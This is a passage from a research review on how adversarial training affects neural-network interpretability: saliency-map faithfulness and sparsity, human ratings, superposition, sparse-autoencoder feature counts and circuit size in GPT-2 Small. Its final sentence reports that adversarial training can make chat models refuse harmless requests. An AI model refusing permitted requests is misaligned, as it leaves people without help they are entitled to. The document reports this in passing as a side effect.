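Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured all four qualities. They trained each network normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added block that blurs the internal features after the first layer or block of layers. The blurring block has some learned weights of its own, so only the first two networks are a strict matched pair. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. These are the results for plain gradients:

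| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Sparsity (Gini) | Output instability (ROS) | Faithfulness (ROAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
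| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the saliency maps much sparser on the first two datasets and more stable under input noise on all three. Smoothing increased this stability further. But output instability rose in every case, which Bhusal and colleagues present as a hidden drawback of adversarial training.

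I think some of this increase in measured instability may come from the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. Suppose a small change to an image alters an ordinary network's map by 20% and its raw scores by 2, for a ratio of 0.1. If the same change alters a robust network's map by only 10% and its raw scores by 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. The robust network's map is steadier, but it gets a higher, and therefore worse, ratio because adversarial training has done its job and kept the raw scores from changing much. The formula also divides each pixel's change by its original importance, so pixels with almost no importance can dominate the result, and sparse maps have more of these pixels. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately would show how much of the increase is real.

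Adversarial training raised faithfulness slightly on CIFAR-10 and barely changed it on the other two datasets. The choice of map affected faithfulness more than adversarial training did. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a black image to the real one, then multiply it by the pixel values. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, switching to them raised faithfulness from 0.20 to 0.42 without reducing accuracy. With integrated gradients, adversarial training raised faithfulness further to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette.

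The ImageNette results are weak evidence about robustness. The adversarially trained network had only 12.2% robust accuracy, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It also lost 25 percentage points of clean accuracy with a training perturbation budget of 1/255, while Hou and Liu's ResNet-18 lost 0.2 points at that budget on Tiny-ImageNet. Each attack step during training was twice the size of the whole budget, so the attack could only jump between the extremes of the allowed range.

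All the map scores come from 1,000 images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out misclassified images, for which someone checking a model would most need an explanation.

### Sparsity and stability at a lower price

An earlier study got much of the gain in sparsity with little loss of accuracy. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, compared ℓ∞ adversarial training with ordinary training that penalizes the absolute size of the weights. The table shows changes relative to plain ordinary training, for maps made with integrated gradients:

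| Dataset | Gini, adversarial | Accuracy lost (points) | Gini, weight penalty | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.06 | 0.8 | +0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.06 | 4.7 | +0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 | 0.6 | +0.022 | 1.5 |
| Mushroom (table of features) | +0.06 | 2.5 | +0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (table of features) | +0.17 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.1 |

The last two models were logistic regressions, where sparse weights directly produce sparse maps, and the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. The penalty did not work as well in the deep networks, so a sparse map there doesn't simply reflect sparse weights.

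Bhusal and colleagues used the same CIFAR-10 training setup but a much larger attack budget. The Gini index for integrated gradients rose by 0.10, only slightly more than the 0.081 at the smaller budget, but accuracy fell by 10.4 points instead of 0.6. A small budget therefore seems to provide most of the gain in sparsity, as it does for recognizable gradients.

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models with common losses, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on unstable explanations. Integrated gradients split the change in loss between two inputs into one share per feature. The worst ℓ∞ attack moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so every share is positive or zero, and the sum of the shares' absolute values equals the extra loss the attack causes. This sum is the penalty, and adding it to the ordinary loss gives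 the loss under attack.

These benefits may not extend to every kind of data. Cresswell notes that people often find robust features easier to interpret in images, but that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful for some other types of data. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that robustly trained models gave more consistent explanations based on fewer features for student data, though consistent explanations are not necessarily faithful.

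### Conflicting evidence on faithfulness

*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that adversarial training often failed to make traffic-sign classifiers' saliency maps more faithful, while pruning (removing 10–20% of the weights, before or after training) often succeeded. On LISA, a dataset of American signs, accuracy fell faster under ROAD for almost all the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the ordinary or adversarially trained one, which indicates more faithful maps. Adversarial training at a budget of 0.01 also made the maps less sparse, lowering their Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05.

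The results have several exceptions. At a budget of 0.1, adversarial training did improve faithfulness, though less than pruning. With plain gradients on a ResNet-18, the adversarially trained network had the steepest drop until half the pixels were removed, although its clean accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 98.3% after ordinary training. On German signs, the pruned networks were about as faithful as the ordinary one. Pruning after training hardly changed the Gini index, but pruning before training sometimes lowered it, by as much as 0.25 on the American signs. Suwal and colleagues still judged by eye that pruning made the maps clearer.

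More generally, ROAD scores are hard to compare between networks because they depend partly on how well each network tolerates missing pixels. A network that tolerates them well loses little accuracy even when the map correctly identifies what it uses. This may explain the ordinary ResNet-18's nearly flat curve, which Suwal and colleagues read as a sign of unfaithful maps. A pruned network might lose accuracy quickly because it is fragile. Subtracting the accuracy each network loses when random pixels are removed would separate the quality of the map from the fragility of the network.

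*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah and colleagues, 2021), which Srinivas and colleagues cited, comes closer to such a control. Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels a map ranked highest or only those it ranked lowest, then measured the difference in accuracy. With a tenth of the pixels kept, maps from robust networks scored roughly 10–30 points higher than maps from ordinary networks on images of house numbers, and the accuracy difference grew with the attack budget on all four datasets. This is good evidence that robust networks' gradients point to informative pixels. But because new networks do the classifying, the test shows where the images contain information about the label and only indirectly what the original network used.

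### What people think of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues showed maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from ten Fashion-MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, with one plain-gradient map from each of the three networks. The students didn't know which network had produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side:

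| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students often called the saliency maps from ordinary models too noisy and those from adversarially trained models sharper but incomplete. Adversarial training raised ratings of sufficiency and trust by about a point each, while smoothing raised sufficiency by a third of a point and barely raised trust.

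These ratings measure satisfaction, which can be misplaced. The students trusted the adversarially trained networks more, although those networks were about ten points less accurate on clean images from both datasets. One student praised a smoothed map because it "better matches the object", but a faithful map won't match the object if the network relies on the background. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) also describes a study by Chu, Roy and Andreas in which no saliency map affected trust in a model that guesses people's ages.

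Radiologists have given a more demanding kind of rating. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, asked six of them how clearly each map pointed to the disease in a scan, from 0 (no relation) to 5 (unambiguous). Each rated 100 images of each type:

| Scans | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, dual normalization |
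|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The last column comes from networks that rescale their internal activations separately for clean and attacked images. Their diagnostic performance did not differ significantly from that of the ordinary networks, so better-rated maps do not have to come with lower accuracy.

Han and colleagues also tested whether training on images altered with random noise would work as well as adversarial training. One radiologist rated the maps from adversarially trained networks best, with an average score of 2.14, compared with 1.35 for strong noise and 1.14 for weak noise.

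The radiologists could compare each map with a known diagnosis, but a low score could mean either that the map was bad or that the network was using the wrong evidence. If a network relied on a hospital's printed label, an accurate map would highlight the label and score 0. Han and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the maps improve diagnosis.

### Predicting and correcting a model

A more direct test of usefulness is simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output on new examples. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts a prediction as right if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

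In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 participants studied a classifier's decisions and then predicted new ones. Some saw real explanations, some saw none, and some saw a map of what stands out in the image, which was unrelated to the classifier. The unrelated maps lowered people's ability to predict the classifier's decisions. One task used a classifier that was deliberately biased in telling huskies from wolves. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), someone relying only on prior knowledge would predict its decisions badly. The experiment compared ways of making maps but did not compare ways of training networks.

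Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested whether people could predict a network's ratings from pictures of its internal features. Participants saw five features that the network uses to recognize an unnamed class, with their weights, and guessed which of three photographs it would rate highest for that class. They were right 63.0% of the time when the network's final layer used only a few features per class, and 35.6% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, when it used all of them. Wong and colleagues illustrated their main results with an adversarially trained network because ordinary networks' features are often hard to read. If the participants saw features from that same network, readable features hardly helped them when the final layer used all of its features.

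One reason may be that a short list of features leaves out too much of a robust network's decision. When ImageNet networks with standard final layers could use only the ten strongest features for each class, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% for the ordinary network and from 61.2% to 29.0% for the robust one.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to testing whether people can correct a model. It used a robust network's features to describe groups of images that a classifier often gets wrong. For example, an ordinary network misclassified 31% of all purses, but 42% of those in which a feature resembling a buckle was weak or absent. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners examined groups that a robust network often misclassified, using heatmaps and exaggerated versions of each feature. All of them could describe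 the feature in at least one of their two cases, and ten could do so in both. They spotted spurious cues, such as the use of hair to recognize seat belts, and mostly proposed collecting more varied data. The study did not test whether their proposals reduced errors, and it had no comparison group working with an ordinary network's features.

A recognizable map might also lead people to assume that a robust network sees images the way they do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on synthetic images designed to make such classifiers disagree. The classifiers predicted the choices of 60 participants better than chance, but not as well as the majority choice of the other participants did. The images were deliberately difficult, so the mismatch is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

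For each network in a matched pair, a test of simulatability would need a control group that sees no maps. Someone who correctly names the object in each picture would match the output of Bhusal and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network about 91% of the time and that of their adversarially trained network about 80% of the time, because the second network makes more mistakes. The test should therefore measure how much the maps improve people's predictions over the control group's, especially on images that the network gets wrong.

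## Internal features and circuits after adversarial training

Saliency maps relate a network's output to its input but show little of the computation in between. To study that computation, researchers can count the features that each network in a matched pair represents, or trace the connections behind a particular answer. Adversarial training often reduces the number of features, but it can increase the number in a wide network trained on an easy task. In one small language model, it also shrank the circuit behind a simple task, but only when the circuit had to reproduce nearly all of the model's behaviour.

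### Superposition in two dimensions

A feature here is a property of the input, such as fur or wheels, that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with two units has room for only two directions at right angles to each other. If it has to represent more features than that, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, so a change in one feature also changes the values the network computes for others.

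Suppose a network receives four numbers, the strength of the evidence for a dog, a cat, a ship and a truck, and has to name the class with the most evidence. All four numbers must pass through a layer with two units. One solution is for dog evidence to push the activation east, cat evidence north, ship evidence west and truck evidence south. The network's dog score is then the distance east, or dog evidence minus ship evidence. Its cat score is cat evidence minus truck evidence. An attacker changes each input by 0.03:

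| | Dog | Cat | Ship | Truck | Dog score | Cat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Attacked | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

After the attack, the network answers "cat", although the right answer is still "dog". A network with four units could score each class by its own evidence and would still answer "dog", by 0.47 to 0.43. Changing the evidence for ships and trucks doubles the effect of the attack, even though that evidence is irrelevant to telling dogs from cats.

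The effect can be much larger with more features. If each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and the attacker changes its strength by δᵢ, the reading of feature j changes by

Σᵢ δᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

If a hundred features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and each change by 0.01, together they move feature j's reading by 0.1. Changing feature j itself by 0.01 would move that reading by only 0.01.

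Ordinary inputs seldom cause such errors, because most features are absent from any one input and the few that are present interfere only slightly. An attacker can activate many interfering features at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this as an explanation for adversarial examples and found that the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed. If this explanation is correct, removing superposition should also lower accuracy, because the network can then represent fewer features.

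### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 units and is trained to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition indirectly, by varying how often each feature is present. Rare features seldom occur together, so the network can represent more of them without much interference.

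They first trained 30 networks on data in which each feature appeared in anywhere from every input to one input in ten. The attack could move an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Superposition and vulnerability rose together as features became rarer, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the attack from the 2022 work. The main exception was a temporary drop in vulnerability when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, as in the dog and ship example.

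Making features rarer also changes the data, which could affect vulnerability by itself. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make the networks look less vulnerable, because fewer active units give the attacker fewer routes to the output. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Arora and colleagues (2026) caution that the formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

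In their second experiment, Gorton and Lewis kept the same underlying data but trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given feature frequency, these networks represented fewer features per unit than ordinary networks. In the pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the adversarially trained network as in the ordinary one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are harder to attack than others, even at the same level of superposition.

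The true features of a real image network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in their third experiment. An SAE is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. They trained SAEs on the robust ImageNet networks released by Salman and colleagues, which were trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When the SAEs could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, they reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis for it.

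Another possible explanation is that robust networks may just carry less information about the image, since adversarial training usually lowers ImageNet accuracy. Activations that vary in only a few ways are easy to reconstruct whether or not the network's features overlap. It is also somewhat unclear which network was used, because the paper calls it a ResNet-18 but gives its layers the widths of a ResNet-50.

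PGD attacks raised the average number of active SAE features in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351. We would expect this increase if attacks work through interference. But any unfamiliar image might activate extra features, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

### How far interference explains real attacks

The dog and cat example is a small version of a task in Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They prove that, for a linear network and an ℓ2 budget, the change that most increases the lead of class k over class j is

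δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Here W is the matrix that maps the inputs into the narrow layer, and w is the direction along which the network reads each class. Each input should therefore change in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the line from class j to class k. In the example, dog and truck evidence should fall and cat and ship evidence should rise, all by equal amounts, as in the table.

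PGD finds nearly the same attack without the formula. The two attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions and random directions score about 0. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With two units, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also make the task harder, so the 1,000 failed attacks are cleaner evidence that interference can cause vulnerability.

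Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target:

| Units in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
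| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

When this layer is narrow, interference in it strongly influences the attack. Widening the layer removes most of that interference but barely improves robust accuracy. The widest version is more fragile relative to its clean accuracy, keeping about 15% of its correct answers under attack compared with 20% for the narrowest.

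Stevinson and colleagues argue from the accuracy figures that limited capacity alone does not explain vulnerability, since accuracy on corrupted images did rise and fall with clean accuracy. The same figures suggest that interference near the output is not the main reason these networks are vulnerable, though earlier layers may still contain plenty of it. Stevinson and colleagues themselves claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input.

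Weight decay can produce similar interference without a narrow layer. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of directions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A difference in weight decay between two supposedly matched models could therefore affect superposition as well as calibration. Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on these arrangements to future work.

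### When adversarial training adds features

If vulnerability came mainly from superposition, adversarial training should reduce superposition in every network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They count a layer's effective features in four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the layer's activations.
2. Add up how strongly each SAE feature activates over many inputs, and divide by the total for all features. This gives its share, pᵢ.
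3. Compute the effective number of features, F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).
4. Divide F by the number of units. A result above 1 indicates superposition.

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. In toy networks, where the right answer is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the weights.

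Bereska and colleagues trained fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18s with PGD at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they varied the difficulty by changing the number of classes. With two classes, stronger adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With all ten classes, the number fell by as much as 60%, especially in early layers. With three classes, it often rose at a budget of 0.1 and then fell at 0.3.

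The effect also depended on network size. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every version of the MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained features even with all ten digits. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training hardly changed the total number of features at a quarter of the network's normal width, but raised it strongly at double width. Early layers lost up to half of their features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. Narrowing the network to a quarter of its width removed the gains in the late layers.

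The sign of this side effect can therefore depend on the fixed model size an experimenter chooses. Adversarial training would appear to remove features in a matched pair with 8 hidden units and to add them in a pair with 512. Both comparisons would be sound, but neither result would hold at the other size. Testing matched pairs at several widths would show where the effect changes sign.

Some of the falls may have occurred because training failed. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks gave every digit the same label after adversarial training, and a network that does this needs few features. The budgets are also large for CIFAR-10. If they are ℓ∞ budgets on a 0–1 scale, 0.1 is already about three times the usual 8/255. Accuracy figures for each network would help to distinguish efficient robust networks from failed ones.

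The size of the rise in wide ResNets is also uncertain, though the evidence for its direction is better. Bereska and colleagues report the change in feature count per unit of budget, relative to the count without adversarial training, and at double width this slope approaches 80. Taken literally, that would mean 25 times as many features at a budget of 0.3, far more than the fourfold rise they report for individual layers.

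The results of Bereska and colleagues contradict the prediction that robust networks always have fewer features. They also make it less likely that robust networks have readable gradients simply because they represent fewer features. Bereska and colleagues write that the results also contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, but this seems too strong. A layer with 500 units can go from 100 effective features to 200 without superposition, because it still has more units than features.

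The ImageNet findings may fit this pattern. Sorting photographs into a thousand classes is demanding for a ResNet-18, so we would expect adversarial training to remove features there, and Gorton and Lewis's SAE results suggest that it does.

Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, looked for overlap without SAEs. Their networks contain gates that open or close the paths from input to output, so they could measure how far two images use the same paths. They trained small networks, normally and adversarially, to tell two digits apart. For all six pairs of digits in their main results, the paths used by an attacked image overlapped less with those of the other digit after adversarial training than after normal training, but on clean images the overlap between digits was larger. In these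 networks, adversarial training mainly limited how much an attack could increase the overlap.

### Which features disappear

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked which features a network drops when adversarial training does reduce superposition. The experiment used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 units. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6.0, and seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak features represented non-robust features, which are informative on clean data but easy for an attacker to change.

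After adversarial training, the network represented all 30 strong features and none of the weak ones at each of four feature frequencies. After ordinary training, it represented all 100 features at the two lowest frequencies. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to represent.

The clear-cut result depends a lot on the numbers chosen. The attack could move each input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. An attack of size 1 can cancel 25 weak features even when each is at its full strength of 0.2. Because the loss is squared error, ignoring a weak feature adds at most 0.04 to it, compared with 36 for a strong feature. This resembles Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem, where the attack also exceeds the signal in each weak feature. Features in real images probably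 vary more gradually in strength, so a network may weaken some of them without dropping them.

### A matched pair of language models

Having fewer features may make a network easier to describe without making its computation simpler. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested both in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. All the models started from the same checkpoint and were trained on the same billion tokens (pieces of text) in the same order. One continued ordinary next-token training, while six others were trained with a weight of 20% or 50% on the loss under attack.

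The attack uses ten steps of PGD to shift the vectors that represent the tokens by up to 5%, 7.5% or 10% of their average length, without changing any words. Elimadi required the models to resist this attack nearly as well as a one-step attack, to avoid choosing one that only seemed robust. This was sensible because an earlier attempt at training from scratch with a one-step attack had produced another case of catastrophic overfitting, with a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under ten steps.

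The main comparison is between the ordinary model and the most robust of the four adversarially trained models that passed this check. The attack raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

The main task is indirect object identification, in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to", it should continue with "Anna". The two models preferred the right name 99.6% and 99.4% of the time. Their similar accuracy matters because a model that had partly lost this ability might have a smaller circuit for that reason alone.

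Elimadi trained SAEs on the activations entering the eighth of the model's twelve blocks (counting from zero), each with 12,288 features and an average of 32 active per token:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| SAE reconstruction error | 1.160 | 1.129 |
| SAE features active on the naming task | 1,612 | 1,196 |
| Features accounting for 90% of the estimated effect on the answer | 343 | 276 |

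The reconstruction error fell by only 2.7%, but the difference was consistent across three training runs of each SAE. When the activations were rescaled to a common length, the error fell by about 12%, so smaller activations don't explain the drop. The number of active features fell by 26%.

The six attack settings vary the strength of adversarial training. The number of active features fell with each increase in robustness, though one of the drops was tiny. Reconstruction error fell less steadily. It was 1.124 in a model of middling robustness, 1.143 in the next most robust model and 1.126 in the most robust.

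To find the circuit for the naming task, Elimadi did the following:

1. Estimate how much each of the model's 32,491 internal connections contributes to the preference for the right name.
2. Keep the strongest connections at their normal values.
3. Give every other connection the value it has when the two names in the prompt are swapped.
4. Measure how much of the model's normal preference this recovers. This share is the circuit's faithfulness.

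The table shows the smallest circuit that reached each level, out of a fixed list of sizes that roughly double from one to the next:

| Required faithfulness | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The SAE results alone would suggest a smaller circuit at every level, but the adversarially trained model has a clear advantage only at 90% and above. The full curves show why the gap there is so large:

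| Connections kept | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

The ordinary model's faithfulness barely changes between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so a difference of a few points corresponds to a large difference in circuit size. The adversarially trained model reaches 97% with 2,000 connections but falls to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more connections were added, this model would need 8,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000, a twofold advantage instead of an eightfold one.

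The result at high faithfulness held in the other adversarially trained models. All six reached 95% with 2,000 connections. But Elimadi compared them all with the same ordinary model, so if that model had an unusually large circuit, every comparison would overstate the difference. A second pair, trained on a different collection of text, gives a more independent check. In this pair, the ordinary model needed 8,000 connections for 95% faithfulness and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. At 70%, the ordinary model needed 1,000 and the adversarially trained one needed 512. This reverses the earlier result at 70%, so the ordinary model's advantage at low faithfulness is not reliable.

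Adversarial training clearly hurt performance on another task. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should predict a number above 32. The score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the rest. The original checkpoint scored 0.706, the ordinary model 0.671 and the adversarially trained model 0.442. The score mostly fell as robustness rose. Two models that match on one task can therefore differ a good deal on another. Here too, the adversarially trained model used fewer features and a smaller circuit at 95% faithfulness, but Elimadi does not count this as support because the model also did the task worse.

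The feature counts depend on the SAEs. Elimadi cites work showing that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, and that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful for interpretability. A measure that needs no SAE is consistent with the counts. The variance of the activations fell more quickly from one main direction to the next at each step of the dose series. The circuits don't depend on SAEs either, but Elimadi recovered each one only once, from 200 prompts, and did not measure how much the results vary between sets of prompts or between training runs. The study is by a single independent researcher and covers one main task and one small model, so replication by another group would be valuable.

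### Larger language models

No one seems to have run comparable tests on larger language models yet. Elimadi knows of no earlier study that compares matched ordinary and adversarially trained language models by both their SAE features and the size of their circuits. The closest work on a larger model, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), compares versions of Llama 2 7B, a chat model more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 Small. The paper examines only how the model represents the refusal of harmful requests, and doesn't count features or trace circuits.

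Size is a particular concern here because of the results on network width. A larger model might have enough spare capacity for adversarial training to add features, but it also has to represent a much wider range of things, which would make this less likely. Testing this would require matched pairs of models at two or more sizes, and several tasks on which both models in each pair perform equally well. Such tasks may be hard to find, since adversarial training can also make chat models refuse harmless requests.
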